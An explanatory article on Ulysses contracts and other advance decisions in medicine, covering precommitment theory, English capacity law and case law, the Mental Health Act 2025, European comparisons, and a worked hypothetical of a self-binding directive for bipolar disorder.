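# Ulysses contracts and advance decisions that bind one's future self

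## What is a Ulysses contract, and what other advance decisions are there?

An advance decision is a decision a person makes now about their own later treatment or care, usually because they expect to be too ill or too confused to decide well then. The most familiar kind is a refusal of treatment. For example, someone in good health might write that doctors are not to put her on a ventilator if she becomes permanently unconscious. In a Ulysses contract, by contrast, a person with a recurring mental illness agrees to hospital admission or treatment during a future episode, and tells clinicians to go ahead even if she objects at the time. Psychiatrists and lawyers now mostly call this a self-binding directive. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, date the promotion of such documents to the 1970s and trace them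 to patients' experience of being harmed when treatment came too late.

With either kind, a patient in the hospital may want something different from what they asked for when they signed the document, and somebody has to decide which wish to follow.

### The story and its parts

The name "Ulysses contract" comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have the men tie him to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they should tie him with more rope. Ulysses tells the crew all this and plugs their ears. When the Sirens offer him knowledge of everything that happens on earth, he longs to stay and signals with his eyebrows for the men to untie him. They keep rowing, and two of them pull the ropes tighter.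 Once the ship is out of earshot, they take out the wax and set him free.

Every later version has the same parts as this story. Ulysses binds himself before he hears the song, while he is well informed and under no pressure. His crew enforces the arrangement, with wax in their ears so that they don't hear the song and give in to it too. The trigger, which brings the arrangement into force, is the ship coming within range of the Sirens. Release comes once the ship has passed them, whatever Ulysses wants while he is listening.

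Ryan Spellecy's dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) defends modern Ulysses contracts but finds differences from Homer's original that call for further justification. One is that the crew tied Ulysses up before the song began, with his full agreement, whereas a patient is usually at home and at liberty when an episode starts, so the first use of force is against someone who is already refusing. Another is that everyone aboard could tell where the island was, whereas a psychiatrist has to judge from a person's behaviour whether an episode has begun, and the behaviour may have another explanation.

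Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014), a short popular retelling, describes a 1982 case. J.S., a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia, took a drug that controlled his psychosis but caused tardive dyskinesia, a progressive disorder that made his legs, arms and tongue move uncontrollably. He signed consent forms for an experimental programme that might reduce the movements. The first step was to stop all medication. He became psychotic again and refused the experimental drug. An ordinary consent form records what a patient agrees to, while a self-binding directive is meant to also record what staff should do if he changes his mind while psychotic.

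### Capacity and the kinds of advance decision

Most of the law in this area depends on capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Capacity is judged for each decision at the time it needs to be made. This definition closely follows the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the main statute for England and Wales, under which a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves them unable to do any one of these things. A person can therefore lose and regain capacity, and may have it for a choice about painkillers but lack it for a choice about surgery. A diagnosis alone does not establish that someone lacks capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) cites an American study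 from the 1990s in which most patients with schizophrenia or depression were competent to decide about their treatment.

The Act also contains a presumption of capacity, which means that a person is treated as able to decide until someone proves otherwise. Anyone who believes a patient lacks capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities, after taking all practicable steps to help the patient decide. An unwise choice is not enough to prove that a patient lacks capacity.

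An advance refusal is a decision to refuse a specified treatment if the person later lacks capacity. (The Act uses "advance decision" only for this kind.) If it is valid and applies to the situation, it has the same effect as a refusal made at the time by a patient with capacity. An advance request asks for something to be done later, such as a treatment or, in a few jurisdictions, euthanasia. Requests are weaker than refusals in English law. People deciding in the best interests of a patient who lacks capacity must consider what he wrote while he had it, along with his past and present wishes, but they need not do as he asked.

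A psychiatric advance directive is a document stating a person's wishes about mental health care in a future crisis. It is defined by its subject matter, so it can contain refusals, requests or both. *Psychiatric Advance Directives, a Possible Way to Overcome Coercion and Promote Empowerment* explains that it can also name a proxy, someone to make decisions in the patient's place. According to *Whose voice is heard?* (2026), one influential typology reserved the term for documents with legal force, but later writers also used it for documents without legal force. Some also count the joint crisis plan, which the patient and the treatment team draw up together.

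A self-binding directive is another kind of advance decision. Potthoff and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, identify two features that distinguish it from the other kinds: the person agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and cannot revoke (cancel) that agreement in the circumstances for which they wrote it. The central dispute about advance decisions is who may revoke them, and in what mental state. The two features can also help classify the other kinds.

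| Kind of advance decision | Does the person refuse or authorise treatment? | Can the person cancel it while unwell? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance refusal | Refuses | In English law, only while they still have capacity |
| Advance request | Authorises, or asks for, treatment | There is little to cancel, since it does not bind doctors and present wishes count too |
| Ordinary psychiatric advance directive | Either or both | Depends on local law |
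| Self-binding directive | Authorises, even over a later objection | No, in the circumstances it was written for |

An advance refusal can be as hard to undo as a self-binding directive, since a patient who loses capacity also loses the power to withdraw it. But a self-binding directive requires clinicians to physically intervene on a patient who is resisting them, whereas a refusal requires them to withhold treatment.

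The word "unwell" in the last column does not distinguish between capacity-sensitive and capacity-insensitive directives. A capacity-sensitive directive takes effect only if the person lacks capacity when clinicians come to use it. A capacity-insensitive one takes effect on its stated trigger, such as three nights without sleep and a spending spree, whether or not the person could still pass a test of capacity. Much of the argument over Ulysses contracts is about the second type, but people on both sides do not always make clear which type they mean. The variety of names adds to the problem. Brenna, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Steering clear of Akrasia*, list "Odysseus Transfers" and "Powers of Attorney with Special Provisions" among the labels in use, and blame this variety for confusion among clinicians and ethicists.

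### Two reasons to bind oneself

People bind themselves because they expect to want the wrong thing later, or because they expect to be unable to decide. The economist Robert Strotz analyzed the first case in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A simple version of the model now standard in economics gives the same result with only a few numbers.

Suppose a person values immediate rewards in full but multiplies the value of any delayed reward by 0.6, however long the delay. She can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Today, the 10 is worth 6 to her and the 15 is worth 9, so she plans to wait for the 15. The next day, the 10 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 15 is still a day away and worth 9, so she takes the 10. Her preference has reversed even though she has learned nothing new and the amounts are the same. If the smaller reward is 10,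 the same reversal happens for any larger reward between 10 and about 16.7, where 0.6 times the larger reward equals 10.

Impatience alone does not make someone change her plans. Someone who multiplies by 0.6 for each day of delay values the 10 at 6 and the 15 at 5.4, so she plans to take the 10, and on day one she does. Strotz proved that when the weight on a reward depends on how far off it is, a person will keep to her plans at every later review only if she discounts at a constant rate. Anyone else who foresees that she will change her plans has two options. She can drop the plans she knows she will not follow and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz called consistent planning, or she can remove the later choice, which he called precommitment. In the example, consistent planning gets her the 10, while precommitment gets her the 15, and she would give up as much as 3 today to secure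 it.

On day one this person fully understands her options and would pass any test of capacity. Addiction is the usual medical parallel, and Lundahl and colleagues note that people with substance use disorders are generally considered competent. They describe a similar situation in Stockholm, where some patients with borderline personality disorder will enter hospital only under compulsion because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses over the next few hours. Lundahl and colleagues reject Ulysses contracts for these patients because they probably keep their capacity throughout, but accept that such contracts may be justified in conditions like mania.

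Mania is the main example of the second reason, a predicted loss of capacity. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe people who know that an episode will almost certainly do them enormous damage, and who would rather have people they trust force treatment on them than go through it again. They can also draw on experience that most writers of advance decisions lack. *Why have I not been told about this?* points out that someone with bipolar disorder may have been manic several times and recovered each time, whereas a person planning for dementia has never had it and is unlikely to recover from it.

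Such people also give this second reason themselves. Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, of whom 463 (82%) favoured self-binding directives. Of those in favour, 411 gave the reason that illness distorts their thinking. But of the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 held that their thinking when unwell was valid. The percentages may be unrepresentative, because the survey went to a charity's mailing list and only about one in eighteen people on it completed a questionnaire. The reasons are more informative, and they show that patients with the same diagnosis disagree about whether an episode takes away their judgement.

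### What binding costs

Precommitment is useful, but Strotz argued that uncertainty keeps people from using it more. Nobody knows exactly what they will want later or what choices they will have, so people will also make sacrifices to keep their options open. A change of mind can be a symptom, or it can be a sensible response to something the person did not foresee. If J.S. had bound himself years earlier to keep taking his original drug, he might have been entirely reasonable to refuse it later because of the movements in his limbs and tongue.

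The trade-off fits in one line. Let q be the chance that a later change of mind is a mistake, L the loss that binding prevents when it is one, and G the gain that binding forgoes when the change of mind was right. Binding then prevents an expected loss of q times L and gives up an expected gain of (1 − q) times G, so a person should bind herself only if

qL > (1 − q)G.

Suppose L = 10 and G = 20. If q is 0.8, binding prevents an expected loss of 8 and causes an expected loss of 4, so it is worth doing. If q is 0.6, it prevents a loss of 6 and causes a loss of 8, so it is not. Binding is worth doing only when q is above G/(L + G), which is two thirds here. So a person can think it more likely than not that her later objection will be a mistake and still be right not to bind herself.

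The rule also helps with the choice of trigger, because q only concerns changes of mind that occur after the trigger has been met. A capacity-sensitive directive should have a higher q, since someone who cannot weigh the relevant information is more likely to be wrong, but it takes effect later. By the time a manic patient clearly lacks capacity, she may have emptied her bank account, leaving less of L to prevent. An earlier, capacity-insensitive trigger prevents more of L when the objection is a mistake, but it will also override more objections that are sound. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, from a Dutch psychiatric journal, describes an agreement that favours acting early, allowing treatment even when the patient does not yet meet the legal test of dangerousness.

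Someone who has been through several episodes can make a fair guess at q from how often she was later glad to have got her way. It is harder to say whose values should determine L and G, since the earlier and later selves may value the same week in hospital quite differently. Strotz recognised this problem, calling the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and doubting that respecting the consumer's own choice had any clear meaning in such a case.

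### From economics to psychiatry

Strotz opened his paper with Ulysses' order to the crew. At almost the same time, another economist, Thomas Schelling, reached a related idea by studying negotiation. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.

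Schelling's buyer binds himself to influence the seller, not because he fears changing his own mind. But Schelling noticed that the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet. This weakness matters for every kind of self-binding, because a commitment is only as firm as the person who enforces it. It helps if nobody can influence that person. In Homer, the wax in the sailors' ears serves this purpose by keeping them from hearing the Sirens.

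The philosopher Jon Elster brought these ideas together in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which treated precommitment as a general strategy for people who know they are not always rational. Later writers applied precommitment to constitutions. In psychiatry, Thomas Szasz proposed a "psychiatric will", and according to *Whose voice is heard?*, psychiatric advance directives in general descend from it.

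The early case for Ulysses contracts concerned repeated episodes of mania. Lundahl and colleagues credit it to Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, and to Howell and colleagues, who answered the usual charge of paternalism by arguing that a clinician who refuses to make such an agreement with a capable patient interferes with her liberty. The legal analyses of the 1980s were less encouraging. Rebecca Dresser and Ruth Macklin both saw a problem in making an earlier consent absolutely binding on a patient who now resists, because in many areas of law it is doubtful that past wishes can outweigh present ones. Clinicians also faced possible liability whether they acted on the document or ignored it. Lundahl and colleagues think this may be one reason why Ulysses contracts in the United States became advisory rather than fully binding.

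## When must doctors obey an advance refusal of treatment?

Under sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, doctors in England and Wales must obey an advance refusal if it exists, is valid and applies to the treatment they want to give. Doctors then do not consider whether treatment would be in the patient's best interests, and neither her family nor a doctor who thinks the refusal unwise can override it. A refusal that fails any of these requirements is not binding, but it is still evidence of what she wanted.

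### Making a refusal

The person must be at least 18 and have capacity when she makes the refusal. She must say which treatment she is refusing, and she can limit the refusal to particular circumstances. She can use everyday language, and for most treatments she does not have to write the refusal down.

In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) suggests that a person refusing treatment in advance needs to understand only a few things: what the treatment is, when the refusal will apply, what could happen without the treatment (including death), and when they can change their mind. They can do so while they have capacity, but afterwards the refusal may hold even if they show that they want the treatment. Before the Mental Capacity Act 2005, judges also asked how well informed the person had been. Ruck Keene argues that this now matters only if it bears on the person's capacity.

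Refusals of life-sustaining treatment must meet stricter formal requirements. The person must put the refusal in writing and state that it applies "even if life is at risk". They must sign it, or direct someone to sign for them in their presence, and a witness must sign too. In *An NHS Trust v D* (2012), a man frightened of his upcoming cancer surgery gave his sister-in-law a signed letter in which he refused invasive treatment, including a feeding tube, if its only purpose was to extend a life of reduced quality. He later suffered a cardiac arrest and irreparable brain damage. Because no witness had signed the letter, it did not bind his doctors.

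A small drafting choice can also undo a refusal. In *X Primary Care Trust v XB* (2012), a man with motor neurone disease, who could communicate only by moving his eyes, refused life-sustaining treatment on a form from the internet. Someone had entered a date in the form's "valid until" box. The case reached court days before that date, when he could no longer make a new refusal. The judge found that a professional had entered the date without discussing it with him, so the refusal had no time limit. If he had chosen the date himself, the refusal might have expired, and doctors might have continued the treatment he had refused while he was still conscious.

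Ruck Keene calls advance refusals "very powerful, but very brittle", and recommends adding a statement of values. If a refusal fails on a technicality, a court deciding the patient's best interests may still give her recorded wishes almost decisive weight.

### Proving capacity in the past

Doubts about a refusal usually arise after the person who made it has lost capacity, so the dispute is about whether she had capacity months or years earlier. The presumption of capacity does not quite cover that question, because Parliament wrote it in the present tense. A court must assume that a person has capacity "unless it is established that he lacks capacity". The Act does not explain how to judge past capacity.

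The official Code of Practice presumes that a person who made an advance refusal had capacity to do so. But in *A Local Authority v E* (2012), a case about a 32-year-old woman with extremely severe anorexia who had refused life-prolonging treatment, Mr Justice Peter Jackson asked for clear evidence that she had capacity when she signed. He held that a court should not uphold the refusal if that evidence was "doubtful or equivocal".

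Ruck Keene reconciles the two by comparing advance refusals with wills. A court begins by assuming capacity, but once someone raises a proper doubt, the people relying on the refusal have to prove that its maker had capacity. Suppose two psychiatrists who saw a woman in the week she signed disagree about her capacity, and the judge finds them equally convincing. Her refusal fails under Ruck Keene's approach because nobody has proved that she had capacity, although it would stand if the law presumed past capacity until someone disproved it.

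He defends this result by arguing that doctors would otherwise have to let patients die because of refusals they had good reason to doubt. The doubt must be real, and discomfort with the refusal is not enough. The standard of proof remains the balance of probabilities even when life is at risk. The practical solution is to have someone suitably qualified confirm the person's capacity when they sign. Many people resent this because the Act does not require it, but Ruck Keene replies that being right in principle is little comfort to someone who can no longer decide for herself.

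### Ways a refusal can lapse

A person who still has capacity can withdraw her refusal just by saying so. She also cancels it if she later signs a lasting power of attorney, which appoints someone (an attorney) to decide for her, covering the same treatment. An attorney she appointed before making the refusal has to follow it.

Even a valid refusal does not always apply. It has no force while the patient has capacity, since doctors can ask her. It also does not apply if the treatment or circumstances differ from those she specified, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something she did not foresee would have changed her decision. For example, a new drug might cure a disease she had expected to kill her.

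The most disputed rule is that a refusal becomes invalid if the person who made it has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their "fixed decision". Conduct before the person loses capacity plainly counts. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), decided before the Act, a woman had refused blood transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness and later turned to Islam. The court held that her refusal was no longer valid because it rested on a faith she had given up.

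Ruck Keene sets out a narrow reading of the rule, on which a patient's conduct after losing capacity never invalidates a refusal, because the rule is there for people who could have withdrawn a refusal but did not get round to it. This reading gives doctors a clear line, but they might have to withhold treatment from a patient who is begging for it. In *Re QQ* (2016), Mr Justice Keehan leaned towards holding patients to their refusals. He thought a psychiatric patient's recent, fleeting statements that she would accept medication would not have invalidated her refusal. The remark did not decide the case, since he had already found that she lacked capacity when she made the refusal.

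Mr Justice Poole took the opposite view in *Re PW* (2021), which concerned another Jehovah's Witness. He pointed out that withdrawing a refusal and appointing an attorney both require capacity, while the rule on inconsistent conduct does not mention it. He therefore held that clearly inconsistent words or actions count, whether they come before or after the patient loses capacity. In 2025 he added that it would be "troubling" to disregard a patient who could still say she no longer wanted to be bound. The Supreme Court also gave weight to present wishes in a 2026 ruling on deprivation of liberty, which 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report June 2026 Compendium* (2026) summarises.

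Poole's reading has more support. The two judges would probably disagree about a patient who wavers. Keehan thought fleeting changes of mind were not enough, whereas Poole said fluctuating support for a refusal may well show that it is no longer fixed. These are all first-instance judgments, so a higher court could still decide differently.

Poole's reading also limits what a person can write. E's document told readers not to treat contrary behaviour as a change of mind, and Peter Jackson said he would have found that instruction invalid. The patient in *Re PW* had written that her refusal would stand until she revoked it in writing, and Poole held that she could not enforce that condition. So an English advance refusal cannot tell doctors to ignore whatever the patient does later, as Ulysses told his crew. On Poole's reading, a patient who can no longer withdraw her refusal can still undo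 it by acting against it.

Ruck Keene says a lawyer could also try to reach the same result by arguing that the patient's new feelings are themselves a circumstance she did not foresee, and that she would have decided differently had she known about them. He thinks this comes "perilously close" to replacing her autonomy with paternalism. The argument would let almost any later objection defeat even a clear refusal.

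### When doctors are unsure

Under the Act, a doctor who gives treatment is not liable unless he was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed, while a doctor who withholds it is not liable if he reasonably believed that one existed. Treating is therefore the safer course when there is real doubt. One reason for this is that doctors can later stop a mistaken treatment, but they cannot reverse a death caused by misreading a document.

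Treating someone against her refusal does her serious harm. A hospital trust paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant after staff fed her through a tube for 22 months against her advance refusal. Doctors who ignore a binding refusal may also face criminal charges. Ruck Keene argues that doctors cannot claim genuine doubt about whether a refusal is binding unless they have looked into it.

If doubt remains, someone should apply to the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who may lack capacity. Doctors can keep the patient alive while they wait for its ruling.

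### A worked case: Re AB

Mr Justice Poole (2025) applied most of these rules to one document in *Re AB*. AB was an active man in his early forties. On 3 April 2024 he apparently signed a "living will" that refused, in certain conditions, resuscitation, ventilation, tube feeding and antibiotics for serious infections. On 5 May he had a cardiac arrest that deprived his brain of oxygen. He regained only glimpses of awareness, and a feeding tube kept him alive.

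The two witnesses to the document told nobody at the hospital. AB's fiancée gave it to the hospital trust on 28 August, nearly four months after the injury. The trust decided it was invalid and wrongly recorded that AB had emerged from his disorder of consciousness. In November his fiancée went to court, but mainly to keep his family away from him. The judge learned only in January 2025 that AB might be receiving treatment he had refused.

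Poole first had to work out when the refusal applied. AB had listed several conditions, including "bad brain damage" from which he was unlikely to recover enough to live without full-time care. The last was that he was unlikely to regain the ability to make these decisions. Poole read this as a condition that had to be met along with one of the others, because AB cared so much about deciding for himself that he would have wanted the chance to do so.

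On this reading, the refusal depended on a prognosis, which doctors often cannot give in the first weeks after a brain injury. The expert witness, Professor Wade, explained that recovery from this kind of injury happens mostly in the first few weeks and stops within about six months. AB therefore had no realistic prospect of regaining awareness after early November 2024. If the document was genuine, staff had been feeding him against his wishes for at least six months by the hearing in May 2025.

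Poole then considered whether AB had done anything inconsistent with the refusal. AB had sometimes smiled when his fiancée or family were there, but he was incapable of any thought about the document, so the smiles did not count. AB could not have foreseen that his friends would keep quiet for so long, but Poole was certain that the delay would only have strengthened AB's decision. Poole ruled that the refusal was valid and applicable, provided AB had signed it.

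AB's mother said that he had not made the advance refusal, or that someone had pressured him into it. The family thought the language did not sound like his, and the document gave the wrong pet name for his grandmother. Poole found these concerns serious enough for a four-day hearing, but the family dropped the allegations, as Celia Kitzinger (2025) reports on an open-justice website. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report June 2026 Practice and Procedure* (2026), the refusal then took effect and treatment stopped.

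The case therefore left open whether undue influence can defeat an advance refusal. The Act has no rule on this, and Poole knew of no court that had decided it. He suggested that the approach used for wills might apply. He also advised anyone making a refusal to give a copy to their family doctor. In this case, that would have alerted the hospital and made it much harder to allege that someone had written the document after the injury.

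### Psychiatric treatment

An advance refusal protects a person much less once she is detained under the Mental Health Act 1983. Clinicians can treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent, so they can give her antipsychotic medication even if she refused it in advance, although Ruck Keene says they should give her refusal great weight. The main exception is electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which passes an electric current through the brain to cause a brief seizure. Clinicians cannot give ECT against a valid advance refusal unless the treatment is immediately necessary to save the patient's life or prevent a serious deterioration.

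Parliament has changed these rules, though most of the changes have yet to take effect. The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, adds a section 57A to the 1983 Act. It covers medication for a detained patient who has capacity and has not consented, or who lacks capacity and has a valid and applicable advance refusal that the medication would conflict with. A decision by her attorney or a court has the same effect as her own refusal. To give the medication, the clinician in charge needs a "compelling reason" and a certificate from an independent doctor, who must first consult a nurse and another professional involved in her care. This protection applies from the start of detention, whereas the older safeguard of a second opinion on medication begins only after three months.

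Doctors have a "compelling reason" to give a refused treatment only if no appropriate alternative is available or the patient has refused every alternative. Suppose a woman with schizophrenia refused haloperidol in advance because of its side effects, and she is now detained and lacks capacity. If another suitable drug is available that she did not refuse, her doctors have no compelling reason to give her haloperidol. If she refused every suitable treatment, they do have a compelling reason, and with the certificate they can give her haloperidol.

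Section 57A therefore protects a choice between treatments much better than a refusal of all treatment. Someone who wants to avoid one drug is better off refusing that drug by name and leaving others open than refusing everything.

Her advance refusal also counts for more in this test than an objection she makes without capacity. If she objected to the second drug while she lacked capacity, that would not be a compelling reason to use the first, although her clinician would have to consider her past and present wishes when choosing.

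Doctors can bypass section 57A in an emergency, for example when medication is immediately necessary to save life or prevent a serious deterioration. The new Act requires a second doctor's certificate for emergency ECT against an advance refusal. If there is a delay in finding that doctor, the treating clinician can sign instead, but only for life-saving treatment.

Section 44 of the Act covers advance choice documents, which are written statements of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment, for a time when she lacks capacity. Health bodies in England and Wales must make information about these documents available and arrange help with writing them for people they think appropriate. In planning this, they must consider the benefits of writing one in the year after leaving hospital.

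Clinicians must consider an advance choice document when deciding on treatment for a detained patient, but the document does not bind them by itself. Section 57A protects a refusal in it only if the refusal also meets the requirements of the Mental Capacity Act. A capable 17-year-old could therefore write an advance choice document, but not a binding refusal.

None of this was in force by mid-2026. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, the changes that took effect on 18 February 2026 covered matters such as conditional discharge from hospital and the transfer of prisoners, and the rest had no timetable. *Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought two more sections into force in April, on private care providers and the reporting of incidents.

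A minister has promised a public consultation on the new Code of Practice in early 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026). NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, expects the first major reforms in 2028 and full implementation to take about a decade. The older rules apply until section 57A takes effect.

### Other European countries

Like England, some other countries treat psychiatric refusals differently. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) compares Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. In all three, a person can make a binding refusal of treatment for a physical illness, even if she will die without it. The three countries' rules on psychiatric care differ.

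| Country | Advance refusals in general care | Psychiatric refusals by detained patients |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, before section 57A begins | Binding | Clinicians can override them, except for ECT outside an emergency |
| Germany | Binding | Binding |
| Netherlands | Binding | Clinicians can override them; psychiatric directives mainly serve to consent in advance |
| Switzerland | Binding | Clinicians can override them |

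They trace these differences to the principles behind each country's law. Swiss law gives heavy weight to clinicians' judgement, while Dutch law is based on the duties clinicians owe their patients. German law is based on rights that everyone holds equally. In 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court applied this reasoning to a detained psychiatric patient. The Dutch use of directives to consent in advance to compulsory treatment raises separate questions.

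Gloeckler and her co-authors think that if people may refuse life-saving treatment for a physical illness, there must be a strong justification for not letting them refuse treatment for a mental one. Danger to other people could be such a justification in some cases, but it cannot justify overriding the refusal of a patient who endangers only herself. Germany avoids this inconsistency between physical and mental illness, but its hospitals may have to detain people they are not allowed to treat.

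A court can also rule the document itself invalid. In July 2026 the Irish High Court ruled against a mentally ill woman's directive that opposed psychiatric treatment even if her life was at risk (The Irish Times, *Mentally ill woman’s advanced healthcare directive ruled invalid by High Court*, 2026).

The European Court of Human Rights set some minimum standards in *Pindo Mulla v Spain* (2024). Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, had registered a directive refusing blood transfusions even if her life was in danger. In 2018 she began to bleed internally, and an ambulance took her to a Madrid hospital known for treating patients without transfusions. While she was on her way, doctors there wrongly told a judge that she had refused all types of treatment. The judge authorised whatever was needed to save her life. She was conscious when she arrived, but surgeons operated and gave her transfusions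 without anyone asking for her consent or telling her about the judge's order.

The court ruled unanimously that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. The judge had acted on incomplete and incorrect information, and nobody had properly examined whether she still had the capacity to decide. The court let each country choose whether advance directives bind doctors, but held that a country with such a system must ensure that it works. It also accepted that if reasonable efforts fail to establish that a patient really refused life-saving treatment, doctors should protect the patient's life.

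## Where can people consent in advance to being treated against their will?

The Netherlands, the Canadian province of Ontario and some American states let people consent in advance to psychiatric treatment that they expect to refuse later. England, Wales and Germany do not. The laws that allow such consent differ on who has to sign the directive, who decides when it takes effect, and what the patient can still do to challenge it.

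### One directive, from drafting to aftermath

Ruth is a hypothetical 41-year-old translator with bipolar disorder. In each of her last two manic episodes, she stopped taking lithium, ran up debts and sent abusive emails to clients. Both times her sister rang the clinic within days, but Ruth was charming when the nurse visited, and three more weeks passed before she was ill enough for doctors to detain her.

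Ruth writes her self-binding directive after eight months of good health, with help from her psychiatrist, her sister and a peer worker, someone who has been a psychiatric patient and now works for the service. They begin with the trigger. Ruth lists five early signs, and the directive takes effect if any three appear within a week: sleeping under four hours for two nights without feeling tired, spending more than £300 in a day on unplanned purchases, writing to clients after midnight, stopping her lithium, and talking about founding a school.

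She then agrees to go to one local hospital but not the other, where she knows too many people. She accepts olanzapine and refuses haloperidol. Staff may keep her for at most 21 days, and must stop earlier if she recovers the ability to decide. She also explains that when her judgement fails, she will be able to recite the side effects of every drug but will not believe that any of it applies to her.

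When a directive is being drafted, part of the psychiatrist's job is to explain what the hospital cannot promise. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, mostly patients with directives and professionals who had worked with them. One man had asked for biperiden instead of antipsychotic medication during psychosis. Biperiden treats the side effects of antipsychotics, not psychosis, so his doctors probably thought they could not properly comply. He concluded that they were trying to save money. A frank conversation during drafting might have kept him from drawing that conclusion.

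Before Ruth signs, a doctor who is not treating her confirms that she has capacity to make the directive. Copies go to the clinic, the hospital and her sister, because treatment can be delayed if the ward doesn't have the document. A psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a woman whose directive asked for medication immediately on admission. Her outpatient team brought it to the ward a week late, and she went without medication until then.

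In March, Ruth sleeps three hours a night for four nights, orders a harpsichord and writes to a former client at 3 a.m. Her sister calls the clinic. The psychiatrist shows Ruth the directive and offers her treatment. Some patients agree at this point, which makes force unnecessary, but Ruth refuses. She says she wrote the document when she was timid and that she has not felt this well in years.

Two clinicians assess her capacity. She remembers both earlier admissions and can explain what olanzapine does. But she is certain that this week is different and cannot consider that she may be becoming ill again, so they conclude that she cannot weigh the relevant information. If they had found that she could weigh it, she would have stayed at home and been able to cancel the directive.

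A judge hears Ruth and her lawyer before staff use force, and checks that the signs occurred, that Ruth lacks capacity and that the proposed treatment is the one she chose. She goes into hospital, regains capacity on the twelfth day and decides to stay until the weekend. If she had still been manic on day 21, the directive would have expired, and the hospital would have had to release her or meet the ordinary legal test for detention.

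A month later the people who drafted the directive meet to review what happened. Ruth had passed her £300 limit at Christmas without becoming ill, so she raises it. She also adds a drug that helped her sleep. A Dutch patient told van Melle and colleagues that she did the same, learning more with each episode about which medicines she could accept and writing it down.

### Acting early or waiting

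Suppose Ruth's sister calls three days earlier, when Ruth shows three of her warning signs but can still laugh at herself. Ruth agrees that she may be getting ill, but wants to wait until Friday before deciding about hospital. A capacity-insensitive directive would require her admission anyway. A capacity-sensitive one would leave the decision to her, but by Friday she may no longer be able to decide.

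Gergel and Owen use the case of P to show how waiting to treat someone can harm them. P was a 48-year-old former electrician who had been admitted about twenty times. During one episode, people stripped his flat of everything he owned, including the bed. For three years he had been asking doctors to detain him as soon as an episode began. His family recognised the early symptoms and reported them, but at that stage P seemed in control and did not meet the threshold for compulsory treatment.

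Acting early also has a drawback, because the early signs of mania look a lot like ordinary life. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory admission and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed two of eight signs. The eight included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner, buying presents and a "basic rejecting attitude".

The number of signs a directive requires greatly affects how often it would be triggered by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight signs appears in one ordinary week out of twenty, independently of illness and of the other signs. Two or more will then coincide in 5.7% of ordinary weeks, or about three weeks a year. If the directive requires three signs, the figure falls to 0.6%, or about one week in three years. Real signs probably cluster more than this, since someone who has friends to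 dinner is also likely to spend more that week. A capacity assessment would catch most of these false alarms, but under a capacity-insensitive directive, avoiding them depends on how well the patient chose her list.

### Gergel and Owen's proposal

Gergel and Owen want doctors to be able to act early without overriding patients who can still decide for themselves. Doctors normally turn to an advance decision only after finding that the patient lacks capacity. Under this proposal, they would also use it to judge whether the patient has lost capacity.

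The clinical team first takes the listed behaviours as signs of an episode and offers the agreed treatment. If the patient refuses it, they must assess her capacity immediately, taking into account what she wrote about her illness. If they find she lacks capacity, she receives compulsory treatment along the lines she set out, under the usual supervision of tribunals or courts. Her views on how long it should last would carry weight but not be binding. She can revoke the directive at any time while she has capacity.

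The reasoning is based on how mania affects people. A confused patient on a medical ward typically has trouble understanding or remembering information, but someone with mania may do both perfectly well and still fail to see that it applies to her. Her opinions can seem consistent in a single interview, but an assessor who has the directive can compare them with the opinions she holds when well, and may notice a change that a stranger would miss.

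This improves on assessing P as though he had no history, but it may not close the gap. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. Those patients were already ill enough to be in hospital, so the figure is weak evidence about the first few days of an episode, when a directive is supposed to work. Gergel and colleagues later wrote that the main concern about self-binding directives is how to be sure that capacity is impaired when clinicians intervene early.

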